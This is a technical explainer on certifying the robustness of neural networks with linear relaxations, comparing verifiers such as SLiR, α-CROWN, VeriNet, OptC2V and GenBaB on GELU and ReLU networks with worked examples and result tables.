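*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* compares these methods on two convolutional GELU networks, with 2,608 neurons for MNIST and 5,376 for CIFAR-10. The tests used 100 images per dataset, skipped misclassified ones, and set ε to 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent found no counterexample for 92 MNIST images and 60 CIFAR-10 images, so a sound verifier can verify at most that many. The times are totals for all images.

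| Method | MNIST certified | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 64 | 6.7 s | 11 | 13.6 s |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 70 | 3,488 s | 14 | 19,465 s |
| LinSyn | 72 | 1,345 s | 20 | 1,803 s |
| SLiR, starting lines | 72 | 647 s | 20 | 466 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 75 | 5,794 s | 21 | 17,880 s |

SLiR certified the most images on both datasets, and most of its advantage came from its starting lines. Before optimisation, these lines certified more images than α-CROWN's optimised ones, in about a fifth of the time on MNIST and a fortieth on CIFAR-10. Optimising them added three MNIST images and one CIFAR-10 image, but made the total time about 9 times as long on MNIST and 38 times as long on CIFAR-10. LinSyn, which does not optimise its lines, also did better than α-CROWN.

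α-CROWN probably doesn't catch up with SLiR because of where its optimisation starts, even though the useful lines for a range containing zero are so limited. SLiR first chooses its lines to minimise the area between them, whereas α-CROWN's handmade starting lines for GELU are sometimes much looser. Both methods took only 20 steps for each output bound, and more steps might narrow the difference.

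The times also depend on the hardware. Each run used four CPU cores, while α-CROWN's usual advantage comes from running on a GPU. LinSyn's times are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to replace one of its software libraries to run it.

The abstract's claim that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties is about LiSHT, a different activation function, for which SLiR certified 86 images and an earlier method certified 11. For GELU, SLiR improved on the best competing results by a few images. It found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 17 MNIST images and 39 CIFAR-10 images.

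### The formula that actually runs

Software computes GELU in two ways. One uses the exact definition, aΦ(a). The other uses an approximation,

0.5a(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(a + 0.044715a³))).

Paulsen and Wang use the tanh approximation of GELU, while *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* uses the exact formula for the same benchmark.

The two formulas never differ by more than about 0.0005, but which one is larger depends on the input. At a = 1 the exact value is 0.84134 and the approximation gives 0.84119. At a = 2 they give 1.95450 and 1.95460. An envelope that touches one curve can therefore cut off part of the other. If u = 2, the chord for the exact formula ends at 1.95450, so it wrongly excludes the 1.95460 that a network using the tanh formula outputs there. The tangent at a = 1 requires an output of at least 0.84134 at that point, so it wrongly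 excludes the same network's output of 0.84119.

Such a small error rarely changes a verdict, but a proof must still account for it. We can either build the envelope for the formula the network uses, or move both lines outwards by a proved limit on the difference between the two formulas. Moving each of the exact formula's lines outwards by 0.0005 is enough to enclose both versions. In the running example, this lowers the bound at ε = 0.4 by only 0.001, to 0.219.

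The difference can be far larger with a cruder replacement. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process encrypted data. The encryption scheme allows only addition, multiplication and moving entries within a list, so a polynomial must replace every activation function, including GELU. A polynomial can follow GELU closely on a chosen range, but outside that range it diverges to plus or minus infinity.

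Designers usually choose the ranges by running sample inputs and recording the pre-activations, but an untested input can produce more extreme pre-activations than any sample did. Kern and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for such inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, it could slightly change about 47% of ordinary images in a way that corrupted the output. To prevent this, they compute pre-activation bounds that hold for every allowed input, fit the polynomials to those ranges, and prove a bound on the difference between the new network's output and the original's.

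## When is the program's answer a certificate, and when only a test?

For each rival class, a linear-programming solver returns the smallest margin on the relaxation polytope and a point where the margin takes that value. The point includes an input from the ε-ball, and we can run the real network on that input at almost no cost. This leads to one of three outcomes:

1. If the minimum is positive for every rival, we have a certificate.
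2. If some minimum is zero or negative, and the real network gives a rival at least as high a score as the predicted class at the returned input, that input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise the question is undecided.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, attribute the third outcome to a polytope that is too loose.

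The ReLU version of the running example goes through all three outcomes as ε grows. At ε = 0.3, the program's minimum is 1.1 − 3ε = 0.2, which is a certificate. At ε = 0.4, the minimum is −0.1, but the earlier solution, (0.4, 0) with z = (0.75, 0.75), is spurious because the network never produces it. The real margin at that input is 0.2, so robustness is undecided.

At ε = 0.6, the program's minimum is −0.7, and the solver may return (0.6, 0) with z = (1.05, 1.05). At that input, the network computes z = (0.8, 0.8) and a margin of −0.2, so (0.6, 0) is a real counterexample. The program's neuron values are wrong here too, but they don't affect this conclusion because the counterexample is just the input.

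For this network, the undecided cases lie between ε = 0.367 and ε = 0.5, and the prediction is stable in all of them. In the GELU version, an undecided case can also contain a counterexample. At ε = 0.605, the program's minimum is about −0.47, and every input on the side x₁ = 0.605 attains it. If the solver returns the midpoint (0.605, 0), the real margin there is 0.129, which leaves the case undecided. But the corner (0.605, 0.605) has a margin of −0.014, so it is a counterexample. A solver that moves from corner to corner of the polytope would have returned one of the two corners on that side and found a counterexample.

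### Searching from a spurious solution

A spurious solution can still be a good starting point in the search for a real counterexample. VeriNet, the verifier Henriksen and Lomuscio built in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, uses it this way. For each rival, VeriNet uses a linear-programming solver to check whether any input in the ball could bring the margin down to zero, according to linear bounds on the output. If no input could do so for any rival, the prediction is stable. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the solver's inputs through the real network and compares the predicted class with all rivals, because an input found for one rival may favour another. If no rival wins, it adjusts the input by gradient descent to lower the real margin. In the GELU example, the margin has zero slope in the x₂ direction at (0.605, 0), so the input would have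 to be moved slightly off that point before the search could descend to a corner.

If the search fails, VeriNet splits a neuron's range in two and starts again on each part. In tests on three fully connected MNIST networks, it found all the known counterexamples in less than a second each and had to split neurons for only one of them. An older verifier without the gradient search ran for an hour on several of the same cases without an answer.

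Splitting doesn't settle every case in a reasonable time either. The next table gives VeriNet's results on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU neurons, using 50 images at each ε and a limit of one hour per image. The values of ε are in steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| ε | Certified | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
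| 10 | 1 | 6 | 43 |
| 15 | 0 | 19 | 31 |

As in the running example, undecided cases are most common at intermediate sizes, because small balls are easy to certify and large balls are more likely to contain a counterexample that a search can find. The 43 undecided images at ε = 10 may include robust and non-robust ones in any proportion.

### What to minimise

The certificate depends on the objective as well as the polytope. To compare objectives, we can write the running example's margin, 1.4 − z₁ − z₂, as f_y − f_j, where f_y = 1.4 − z₁ is the predicted class's score and f_j = z₂ is the rival's.

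Minimising f_y − f_j directly gives the certificate of 0.2 at ε = 0.3. Finding the lowest possible f_y and the highest possible f_j in two separate programs is also sound, because the prediction is stable if the lowest f_y exceeds the highest f_j. But at ε = 0.3, both hidden outputs can reach 0.8, so f_y can be as low as 0.6 and f_j as high as 0.8. The difference is −0.2, so the separate programs give no certificate.

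Like interval arithmetic, the separate programs fail because they have their optima at different inputs, here (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3). The real network reaches both optimal values, so the relaxation does not cause the failure. Even the exact ranges of the scores overlap, although the smallest real margin is 0.4.

The loss grows when the two scores share a term. If we add 3z₁ to both, the margin stays the same at every point, so the direct program still returns 0.2. But the lowest f_y is now 1.4 and the highest f_j is 2.8, so the separate bound drops from −0.2 to −1.4. Bounding the scores separately also takes one more program. With ten classes, it takes ten programs, one for the predicted class and one for each rival, while minimising the margins takes nine.

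The same choice arises in bound propagation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) subtract the last layer's weights for one class from those for the other before applying interval arithmetic. This cancels anything the two scores share, so the bound on their difference, the margin, is at least as tight as one computed from their separate intervals. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that the exact range of each margin is enough to decide robustness.

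A third approach is to solve one program and check which class has the highest score at the solution. This can make an unstable prediction look stable, or a stable one look unstable. If we maximise f_y over the polytope at ε = 0.6, the maximum is 1.4, where z₁ = 0. The polytope limits z₂ there to about 1.28, so the predicted class has the highest score at every solution, but the ball contains the counterexample (0.6, 0). If we instead minimise the margin at ε = 0.4, the rival's score is 0.1 higher than the predicted class's at the solution, although the prediction is stable.

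Checking which class scores highest at a solution tests only one point of the polytope, and the network may not be able to reach that point. The result applies to the whole ball only if the program minimized the margin between the predicted class and a rival. If the predicted class then scores higher than the rival at the solution, the minimum margin is positive. The results form a certificate when this holds for every rival, each in its own program.

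### Why softmax can be left out

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …).

We don't need an envelope for the softmax, even though it is nonlinear. The predicted class's probability divided by a rival's is exp(f_y − f_j), which is above 1 exactly when the margin is positive, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) recommends dropping a final softmax from the verification problem for this reason.

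A claim about the probability itself is different. With two classes, "the probability stays above 90%" still amounts to a linear condition, namely that the margin stays above ln 9, or about 2.2. With ten classes, the probability depends on all nine margins at once:

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−m₁) + … + exp(−m₉)).

Putting the nine separate minima into this formula gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be loose because the margins may reach their minima at different inputs. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives bounds on softmax for claims about predicted probabilities. These bounds also apply to transformers, which use softmax inside the network to compute attention scores, so the verification can't leave it out.

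### From single images to certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a given ε. Correctness is a separate requirement because certification shows that a prediction is "*stable*, not that it is *correct*" (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a particular attack finds no counterexample. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The two differ only because certified accuracy counts undecided images as failures, while accuracy under attack counts them as successes.

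The distance between them can be small or enormous. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. The "teacher" learned from adversarial examples alone. The "student" learned to imitate the teacher on attacked images, while a second training objective kept its interval bounds tight. They attacked both with AutoAttack and tried to certify them with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

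| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 is between 65.08% and 68.39%, so the verifier and the attack leave only about 3% of the images undecided. The teacher's could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it. Its certified accuracy of "about 0" is an extrapolation, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

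Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that it varies greatly with the verification method. To compare networks fairly, they gave a mixed-integer solver up to ten minutes per image. If time ran out, they used a linear program instead, and if that could not prove the network robust on the image, they counted the image as attackable.

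### A public demonstration

*Demo 2*, a page on Michael Khalfin's website, applies the relaxation polytope to a network small enough to write out in full. The network classifies MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and has 49 inputs, two hidden layers of three GELU neurons each, and ten logits. Khalfin sets ε to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and restricts the ball to that range so that it contains only valid images. For example, a black pixel can vary from 0 to 0.01.

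We can count the size of the program from this description:

| Part of the program | Count |
|---|---|
| Variables: 49 inputs, 6 pre-activations, 6 GELU outputs, 10 logits | 71 |
| Equalities a = Wz + b: 3 + 3 + 10 | 16 |
| Box inequalities: 2 per pixel | 98 |
| Envelope inequalities: 2 per GELU neuron | 12 |

Khalfin's own count is "49 input constraints + 6 GELU envelope constraints". The 49 treats each pixel's lower and upper limits as one constraint. He explains the 6 as two per neuron for the three neurons in each hidden layer, but that covers only one of the two layers. He lists the equalities among the constraints but does not count them.

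He also writes that such a tiny network allows "exact polytope representations", but later that the polytope over-approximates the network's behaviour. For GELU, the second statement is correct, because no part of the curve is straight. The polytope is exact only if no pre-activation can vary, as when ε = 0. Khalfin (2025) also calls the polytope an over-approximation in *Applying Data Collection Prioritization to Interpreting Neural Networks Using Polyhedral Abstract Domains*, a set of slides on the same approach.

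At ε = 0.01, the over-approximation may be slight. For example, if the absolute values of a first-layer neuron's weights add up to 10, its pre-activation ranges over an interval of length at most 0.2, and the chord is at most about 0.004 away from the GELU curve.

### What its robustness plot shows

Khalfin plots a "robustness rate" against ε for 600 test images. He defines it as the percentage of images for which the linear program "makes the correct prediction within an ε-ball", and reports that it stays high up to ε = 0.02. The rate is still high for the digit 1 at that ε, but starts to fall at a smaller ε for the digit 4.

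The page does not state what the program minimises or maximises, so we can't assume this rate is certified accuracy. It is if Khalfin minimised all nine margins for each image and required every minimum to be positive. If he instead solved one program per image and took the highest logit at the solution, the rate comes from testing one point per image. He adds that the program seems to be a good classifier in its own right. This fits the second reading better, because minimising the nine margins checks a given class and doesn't choose one.

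High rates at small ε don't distinguish these readings, which diverge only as the ball grows. At ε = 0 the polytope shrinks to a single point, the network's actual output, so every objective gives the same answer and the rate equals ordinary accuracy.

Turning the plot into certified accuracy would take a short calculation for each ε:

1. Run the network on each of the 600 images, and count any that it misclassifies as failures.
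2. For each remaining image, minimise f_y − f_j over the polytope for each of the nine rivals.
3. Count the image as certified if all nine minima are positive, and divide the number of certified images by 600.

This needs at most 5,400 programs with 71 variables each, which is little work for a modern solver.

The pre-activation bounds used to build the envelopes must also be valid. Khalfin computes them with interval arithmetic, which for ReLU requires only the function's values at l and u. Those two values are not enough for GELU, because it falls before it rises. If a pre-activation ranges from −2 to −0.1, GELU is about −0.046 at both ends but reaches −0.17 in between. Bounds that missed this dip could make the second layer's envelopes too narrow, and a positive minimum would then not prove robustness. The envelopes must also enclose the tanh formula for GELU, which this network uses.

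When the programs fail to certify an image, the inputs they return could serve as starting points for an attack. Plotting accuracy under that attack alongside certified accuracy would show how many of the 600 images remain undecided at each ε.

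## How much does the relaxation lose, and how is the loss recovered?

At ε = 0.4, the true minimum margin for the ReLU version of the running example is 0.2, but the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.1. The program reaches this bound at the input (0.4, 0), where both pre-activations are 0.6 and the triangles allow both outputs to be 0.75 instead of 0.6.

The triangle is already the smallest convex envelope for a single neuron, so a smaller triangle would not fix this. The point (a, z) = (0.6, 0.75) is a weighted average of two pairs that each neuron can produce, (1, 1) with weight 3/4 and (−0.6, 0) with weight 1/4.

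Neuron 1 has pre-activation 1 only at (0.4, 0.4) and −0.6 only at (−0.4, −0.4). Averaging these inputs with the same weights, 3/4 and 1/4, gives (0.2, 0.2). The same calculation for neuron 2 gives (0.2, −0.2). The program nevertheless allows both outputs to be 0.75 at the input (0.4, 0), because each triangle relates a neuron's output only to its pre-activation, not to the inputs that produce it or to the other neuron's output at those inputs. For an average of inputs to have x₁ = 0.4, every input must lie on that side of the square. Both neurons are always on there, so both averaged outputs at (0.4, 0) would have to be 0.6.

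Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. The relaxation loses the connection between neurons in the same layer, each unstable neuron adds its own loss, and loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. According to Li and colleagues, this build-up prevents linear relaxations from certifying any useful radius in networks with more than about ten layers.

### The convex relaxation barrier

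Suppose we give every neuron the tightest possible envelope, compute every l and u with linear programs, and solve the final program exactly. Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method that relaxes each activation function separately can give a better bound. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to bound propagation and to the dual of the linear program. It even applies to a dual that keeps the real activation functions and uses Lagrange multipliers to penalize violating them, because the best multipliers give the same bound.

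To measure the loss, they compared four methods on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons: Wong and Kolter's backward pass, the best linear program just described, a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit, and projected gradient descent, which searches for counterexamples. The table converts their error rates into certified accuracy. Its last column is the share of correctly classified images for which the mixed-integer solver found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

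| Training | ε | Backward pass | Best linear program | Mixed-integer solver | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

On the first two networks, solving the best linear program certified about 10 percentage points more than the backward pass. The mixed-integer solver certified another 17 points on the first and 27 on the second, so at least that much of the shortfall comes from the relaxation itself. On the network trained for provable robustness, the relaxation lost less than 3 points.

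Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the linear program certified. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained for provable robustness, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks. In the running example, the true radius is about 1.4 times the certified one.

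The survey by Li and colleagues gives the same range of 1.5 to 5 but describes it as a comparison with complete verification. If the range comes from this experiment, as seems likely, that description overstates the loss, because an attack can miss nearby counterexamples and the radius at which it succeeds may be larger than the true one.

Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius, so no fast method can remove the loss in every case. The convex relaxation barrier, however, limits only methods that use a separate envelope for each neuron and treat the ball as a single case. Verifiers overcome this limit by adding inequalities that separate envelopes can't express, or by splitting the problem into cases.

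### Inequalities over several neurons

In the running example, one extra inequality recovers the whole loss. The sum of the pre-activations is a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4, which is at most 1.2 when ε = 0.4. We can use this to bound z₁ + z₂ in each of the four activation patterns:

- If both neurons are on, z₁ + z₂ = a₁ + a₂, which is at most 1.2.
- If only one is on, the sum equals that neuron's pre-activation, which is at most 1.
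- If both are off, the sum is 0.

So z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.2 holds for every input in the ball. Adding this inequality to the linear program excludes the spurious solution with both outputs at 0.75 and raises the minimum to 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, which is the true minimum.

The argument requires checking 2² patterns for two neurons and 2^k for a group of k. A layer also has many possible groups. Verifiers that use multi-neuron inequalities therefore keep the groups small. Li and colleagues rank these inequalities as the tightest but least scalable kind of linear relaxation, and describe two verifiers that use them, k-ReLU and PRIMA, which consider fewer than five neurons at a time.

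Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by adding these inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time, all in the same layer. They choose the neurons using a score adapted from verifiers' rules for deciding which neuron to split. Their method then sums the neurons' upper or lower bounding lines, keeps the slopes, and searches for a tighter constant.

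In the running example, adding the two upper lines gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 1. To improve the constant, we find the largest value of z₁ + z₂ − 1.25x₁ in each activation pattern. It is 0.5 when both neurons are off and 0.7 in the other three patterns. The new inequality must hold in every pattern, so we use 0.7 and get z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 0.7. At x₁ = 0.4 the right-hand side is 1.2, which again gives the exact minimum margin.

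The method also subtracts some lines instead of adding them, which gives 4 sign combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. It repeats the procedure up to ten times before the verifier starts splitting neurons.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries about MNIST networks, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou solved 301 queries with the method and 202 with its usual single-neuron bounds. A version that added inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because computing the inequalities took so long.

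About two thirds of the improvement came from one eight-layer network with LeakyReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. On that network, the partial method answered 98 of 100 questions and the usual bounds answered 33. On a network that multiplies neurons together and uses a softmax, the version with nearly all neurons answered all 36 questions, the partial method answered 29, and the usual bounds answered 10. On many easy questions, the extra inequalities only added time. None of the networks used GELU.

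Semidefinite programming, another form of convex optimisation, can also relate all the neurons in a layer. Li and colleagues rank it as tighter than the single-neuron linear program but looser than multi-neuron inequalities. It takes more computation than linear programming, and verifying a network with about a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day.

### One neuron with all its inputs

The triangle also leaves out how a pre-activation depends on the neuron's inputs, and we can restore that connection without grouping neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU neuron's output together with all its inputs, when each input has a known range.

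To build one of its upper inequalities for a neuron with positive weights, we start with every input at its upper limit U, where the pre-activation is largest. We then move inputs to their lower limits L, one at a time, and stop just before the pre-activation would become negative. Let I be the set of inputs we have moved, h the input whose move would make the pre-activation negative, and r the pre-activation before that move. The inequality is

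z ≤ (sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) over all i in I) + r(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h).

For an input with a negative weight, L and U change places.

For neuron 1 in the running example, we start at (0.4, 0.4), where a₁ = 1. Moving x₂ to −0.4 lowers a₁ to 0.2, and moving x₁ as well would lower it to −0.6. So I contains only x₂, h is x₁ and r is 0.2, which gives

z₁ ≤ (x₂ + 0.4) + 0.2(x₁ + 0.4)/0.8 = 0.25x₁ + x₂ + 0.5.

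At the input (0.4, 0), this inequality limits z₁ to 0.6, its actual value, whereas the triangle allows 0.75. The corresponding inequality for neuron 2 is z₂ ≤ 0.25x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Adding the two gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 1, which is at most 1.2, so the program's minimum is again 0.2.

Moving the inputs in a different order can give a different inequality. Neuron 1 has only two such inequalities, but a neuron with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰. A linear program needs only a few of them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues solve the ordinary linear program, then find the inequality that the solution violates most for each neuron, add it to the program and solve again. To find this inequality, they move the inputs in order of how far along their ranges the solution places them, starting with those nearest the lower end. At (0.4, 0), x₂ is halfway along its range and x₁ is at the top, so x₂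 moves first, as above. A faster version of this search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

They used the inequalities in two verifiers. OptC2V adds them to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them as upper lines in bound propagation. They tested seven networks, six for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, on the first 1,000 images of the matching test set, excluding those the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method certified on three of the MNIST networks, with the average time per image in brackets. The last row gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

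| Method | 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | Large convolutional, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (bound propagation) | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| Upper limit from the attack | 842 | 911 | 831 |

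FastC2V certified more images than the ordinary linear program on six of the seven networks, and in less time. It can get past the barrier that limits ordinary bound propagation because its linear upper bounds don't come from the triangle relaxation. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the ordinary linear program, and on the first network it certified more than twice as many images. It also beat the published results of kPoly, a verifier that uses multi-neuron inequalities, on five of the seven networks. On the fully connected networks, OptC2V left roughly half of the possibly robust images uncertified.

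Inequalities that each involve only one neuron and its inputs can't replace inequalities over several neurons. At the centre of the ball, where x₁ = 0, the single-neuron inequalities allow z₁ + z₂ to be as large as 1, while the joint inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 0.7 allows only 0.7. Adding the joint inequality doesn't change the smallest margin here, because that occurs at x₁ = 0.4, but it could in a network with more layers.

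### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound recovers the loss by removing the triangles one at a time. It first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound isn't positive, it splits an unstable neuron into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. In each case the neuron is linear and needs no triangle, and its sign adds a constraint on the inputs. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. It can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

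At ε = 0.4, the running example needs two splits:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | −0.1 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 0.525 | certified |
| Neuron 1 on | −0.1 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 0.2 | certified |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.6 | certified |

When neuron 1 is off, z₁ = 0 and the constraint a₁ ≤ 0 implies a₂ ≤ 0.8. Neuron 2's upper line then gives z₂ ≤ 0.875, so the margin is at least 0.525 and we don't need to split neuron 2 in this case.

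With neuron 1 on, the bound is no better than at the start. The worst input is now (0.4, 0.4), where neuron 1 outputs exactly 1, but neuron 2's triangle still allows an output of 0.5 when the true output is 0.2. Splitting neuron 2 removes this error. The smallest of the three bounds is then positive and equals the true minimum, 0.2.

This took five linear programs, while checking each region directly would take four. The savings appear in larger networks. If k neurons are unstable and a case becomes positive after j splits, the verifier discards up to 2^(k − j) activation patterns at once.

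In the worst case, the verifier has to split all k unstable neurons, which produces at most 2^k cases. Each case has a single activation pattern and only linear constraints, so a linear program gives its exact minimum, as Li and colleagues explain. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

Bound propagation needs β-CROWN's multipliers to use the constraints that the splits create. When neuron 1 is off, bound propagation without the multipliers gives m ≥ 0.9 − 0.625x₁ + 0.625x₂, whose minimum over the whole square is 0.4. A multiplier of β = 0.625 raises the bound to 0.525, which matches the linear program's bound. In this small tree, the three final cases have positive bounds even with β = 0, but a larger problem could need many more splits without the multipliers.

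### Splitting a GELU neuron

The obvious place to split a ReLU neuron is zero, because the function is linear on each side. GELU is curved everywhere, so we can split its input range at any point, but both of the shorter ranges still need linear bounds, though tighter ones.

In the GELU version of the running example at ε = 0.5, the chords give a lower bound of −0.108 on the margin, whose true minimum is 0.222. Both pre-activations range from −0.8 to 1.2, so we can split neuron 1 at 0. When a₁ is below 0, the new chord is z₁ ≤ 0.212a₁ and the margin is at least 0.461. When a₁ is above 0, the chord is z₁ ≤ 0.885a₁, but the bound stays at −0.108. The corner (0.5, 0.5) still attains this bound, and all of the loss there comes from neuron 2. Splitting neuron 2 at 0 in this case gives bounds of 0.161 and 0.515, so all three cases are certified.

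Other split points give different bounds. In the next table, we split both neurons at the same point. The second column gives the total area between one neuron's upper and lower lines after the split, with each lower line touching the curve at the middle of its range. Without a split, this area is 0.66.

| Split point | Area | a₁ below it | Both above it | a₁ above it, a₂ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
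| 0 | 0.157 | 0.461 | 0.161 | 0.515 |
| 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.208 | 0.301 |
| 0.2 (midpoint) | 0.146 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

GenBaB, the verifier of Shi and colleagues, chooses the point that gives the smallest area, here about 0.15. Finding this point during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes the best split points in advance for a fine grid of l and u values and stores them in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest pair. The calculation took 82 seconds for a GELU network, and the table can be reused for any number of images.

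The split that gives the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. In this example, splitting at the midpoint, 0.2, does slightly better and recovers the true minimum. The margin is smallest at the corners (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), where one pre-activation is 1.2 and the other is 0.2. With this split, the chords touch the curve at both values.

GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. It estimates how splitting each candidate would change the margin's bound, because recomputing the bound for every candidate would be too slow. For each estimate, it updates only the part of the calculation after that neuron. It then substitutes the linear bounds it saved during the first pass, which bound the neuron in terms of the input. An older rule, adapted from BaBSR, ignores some of the terms in this estimate.

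Shi and colleagues tested these choices on the three four-layer CIFAR-10 networks with GELU at ε = 1/255, using the same 100 difficult images per network as in their test of adjustable lines. Each image had a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows how many images they certified.

| Method | Layers of 100 | Layers of 200 | Layers of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
| Older neuron rule, split at midpoint | 64 | 54 | 39 |
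| GenBaB's neuron rule, split at midpoint | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| GenBaB's neuron rule, stored split points | 82 | 65 | 39 |

Splitting nearly doubled the number of certified images on the two smaller networks. It added 12 on the largest, where GenBaB's new rules did no better than the older rule with midpoints.

### Why GELU may need endless splits

Splitting a ReLU neuron at 0 removes its relaxation error, but a GELU neuron's chord still differs from the curve somewhere after any split. In the GELU example at ε = 0.59, the true minimum margin is about 0.020. If we split both neurons at 0, the lower bound on the margin is −0.048 in the case where both are above 0, so we have to divide the ranges again. A ReLU network would have no neurons left to split at this point.

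These further splits do help, because halving a neuron's range divides the largest possible error of its chord by about four. Suppose a verifier keeps splitting the ranges of all the neurons and solves a linear program for each case. There are three possibilities:

1. If the true minimum is positive, the errors eventually become smaller than this minimum. Every case then has a positive bound, and the verifier has a certificate.
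2. If the true minimum is negative, the program's solutions get closer and closer to real behaviour, and one of their inputs eventually turns out to be a counterexample.
3. If the true minimum is exactly zero, the verifier may keep splitting forever. No valid bound can be positive, and the solutions may approach the counterexample without ever reaching it.

In exact arithmetic, the procedure settles every GELU problem except those with a minimum of exactly zero, but the number of splits it needs has no bound that depends only on the number of neurons. Dividing the ranges of k neurons into r pieces each can create r^k cases. For ReLU, r = 2 is always enough, but for GELU, r has to grow as the true minimum approaches zero.

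### Getting more from each case

The number of cases in branch and bound can grow exponentially, so tighter bounds on each case can save a lot of computation. Multi-neuron inequalities can also help tighten these bounds. Li and colleagues describe GCP-CROWN, which takes additional inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and uses them in bound propagation during branch and bound.

A split can also tighten the pre-activation bounds of other neurons. In the ReLU example with ε = 0.4, a₂ cannot exceed 0.8 when neuron 1 is off, so we can lower its upper bound from 1 to 0.8. Redrawing neuron 2's triangle with this value raises the bound for this case from 0.525 to 0.6, the exact minimum. Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses constraints to tighten bounds in this way. Solving a linear program for every neuron would be slow, so Clip-and-Verify handles the constraints one at a time with a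 faster method that runs on a GPU. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2027) reports that Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of cases by up to 96% in its developers' experiments.

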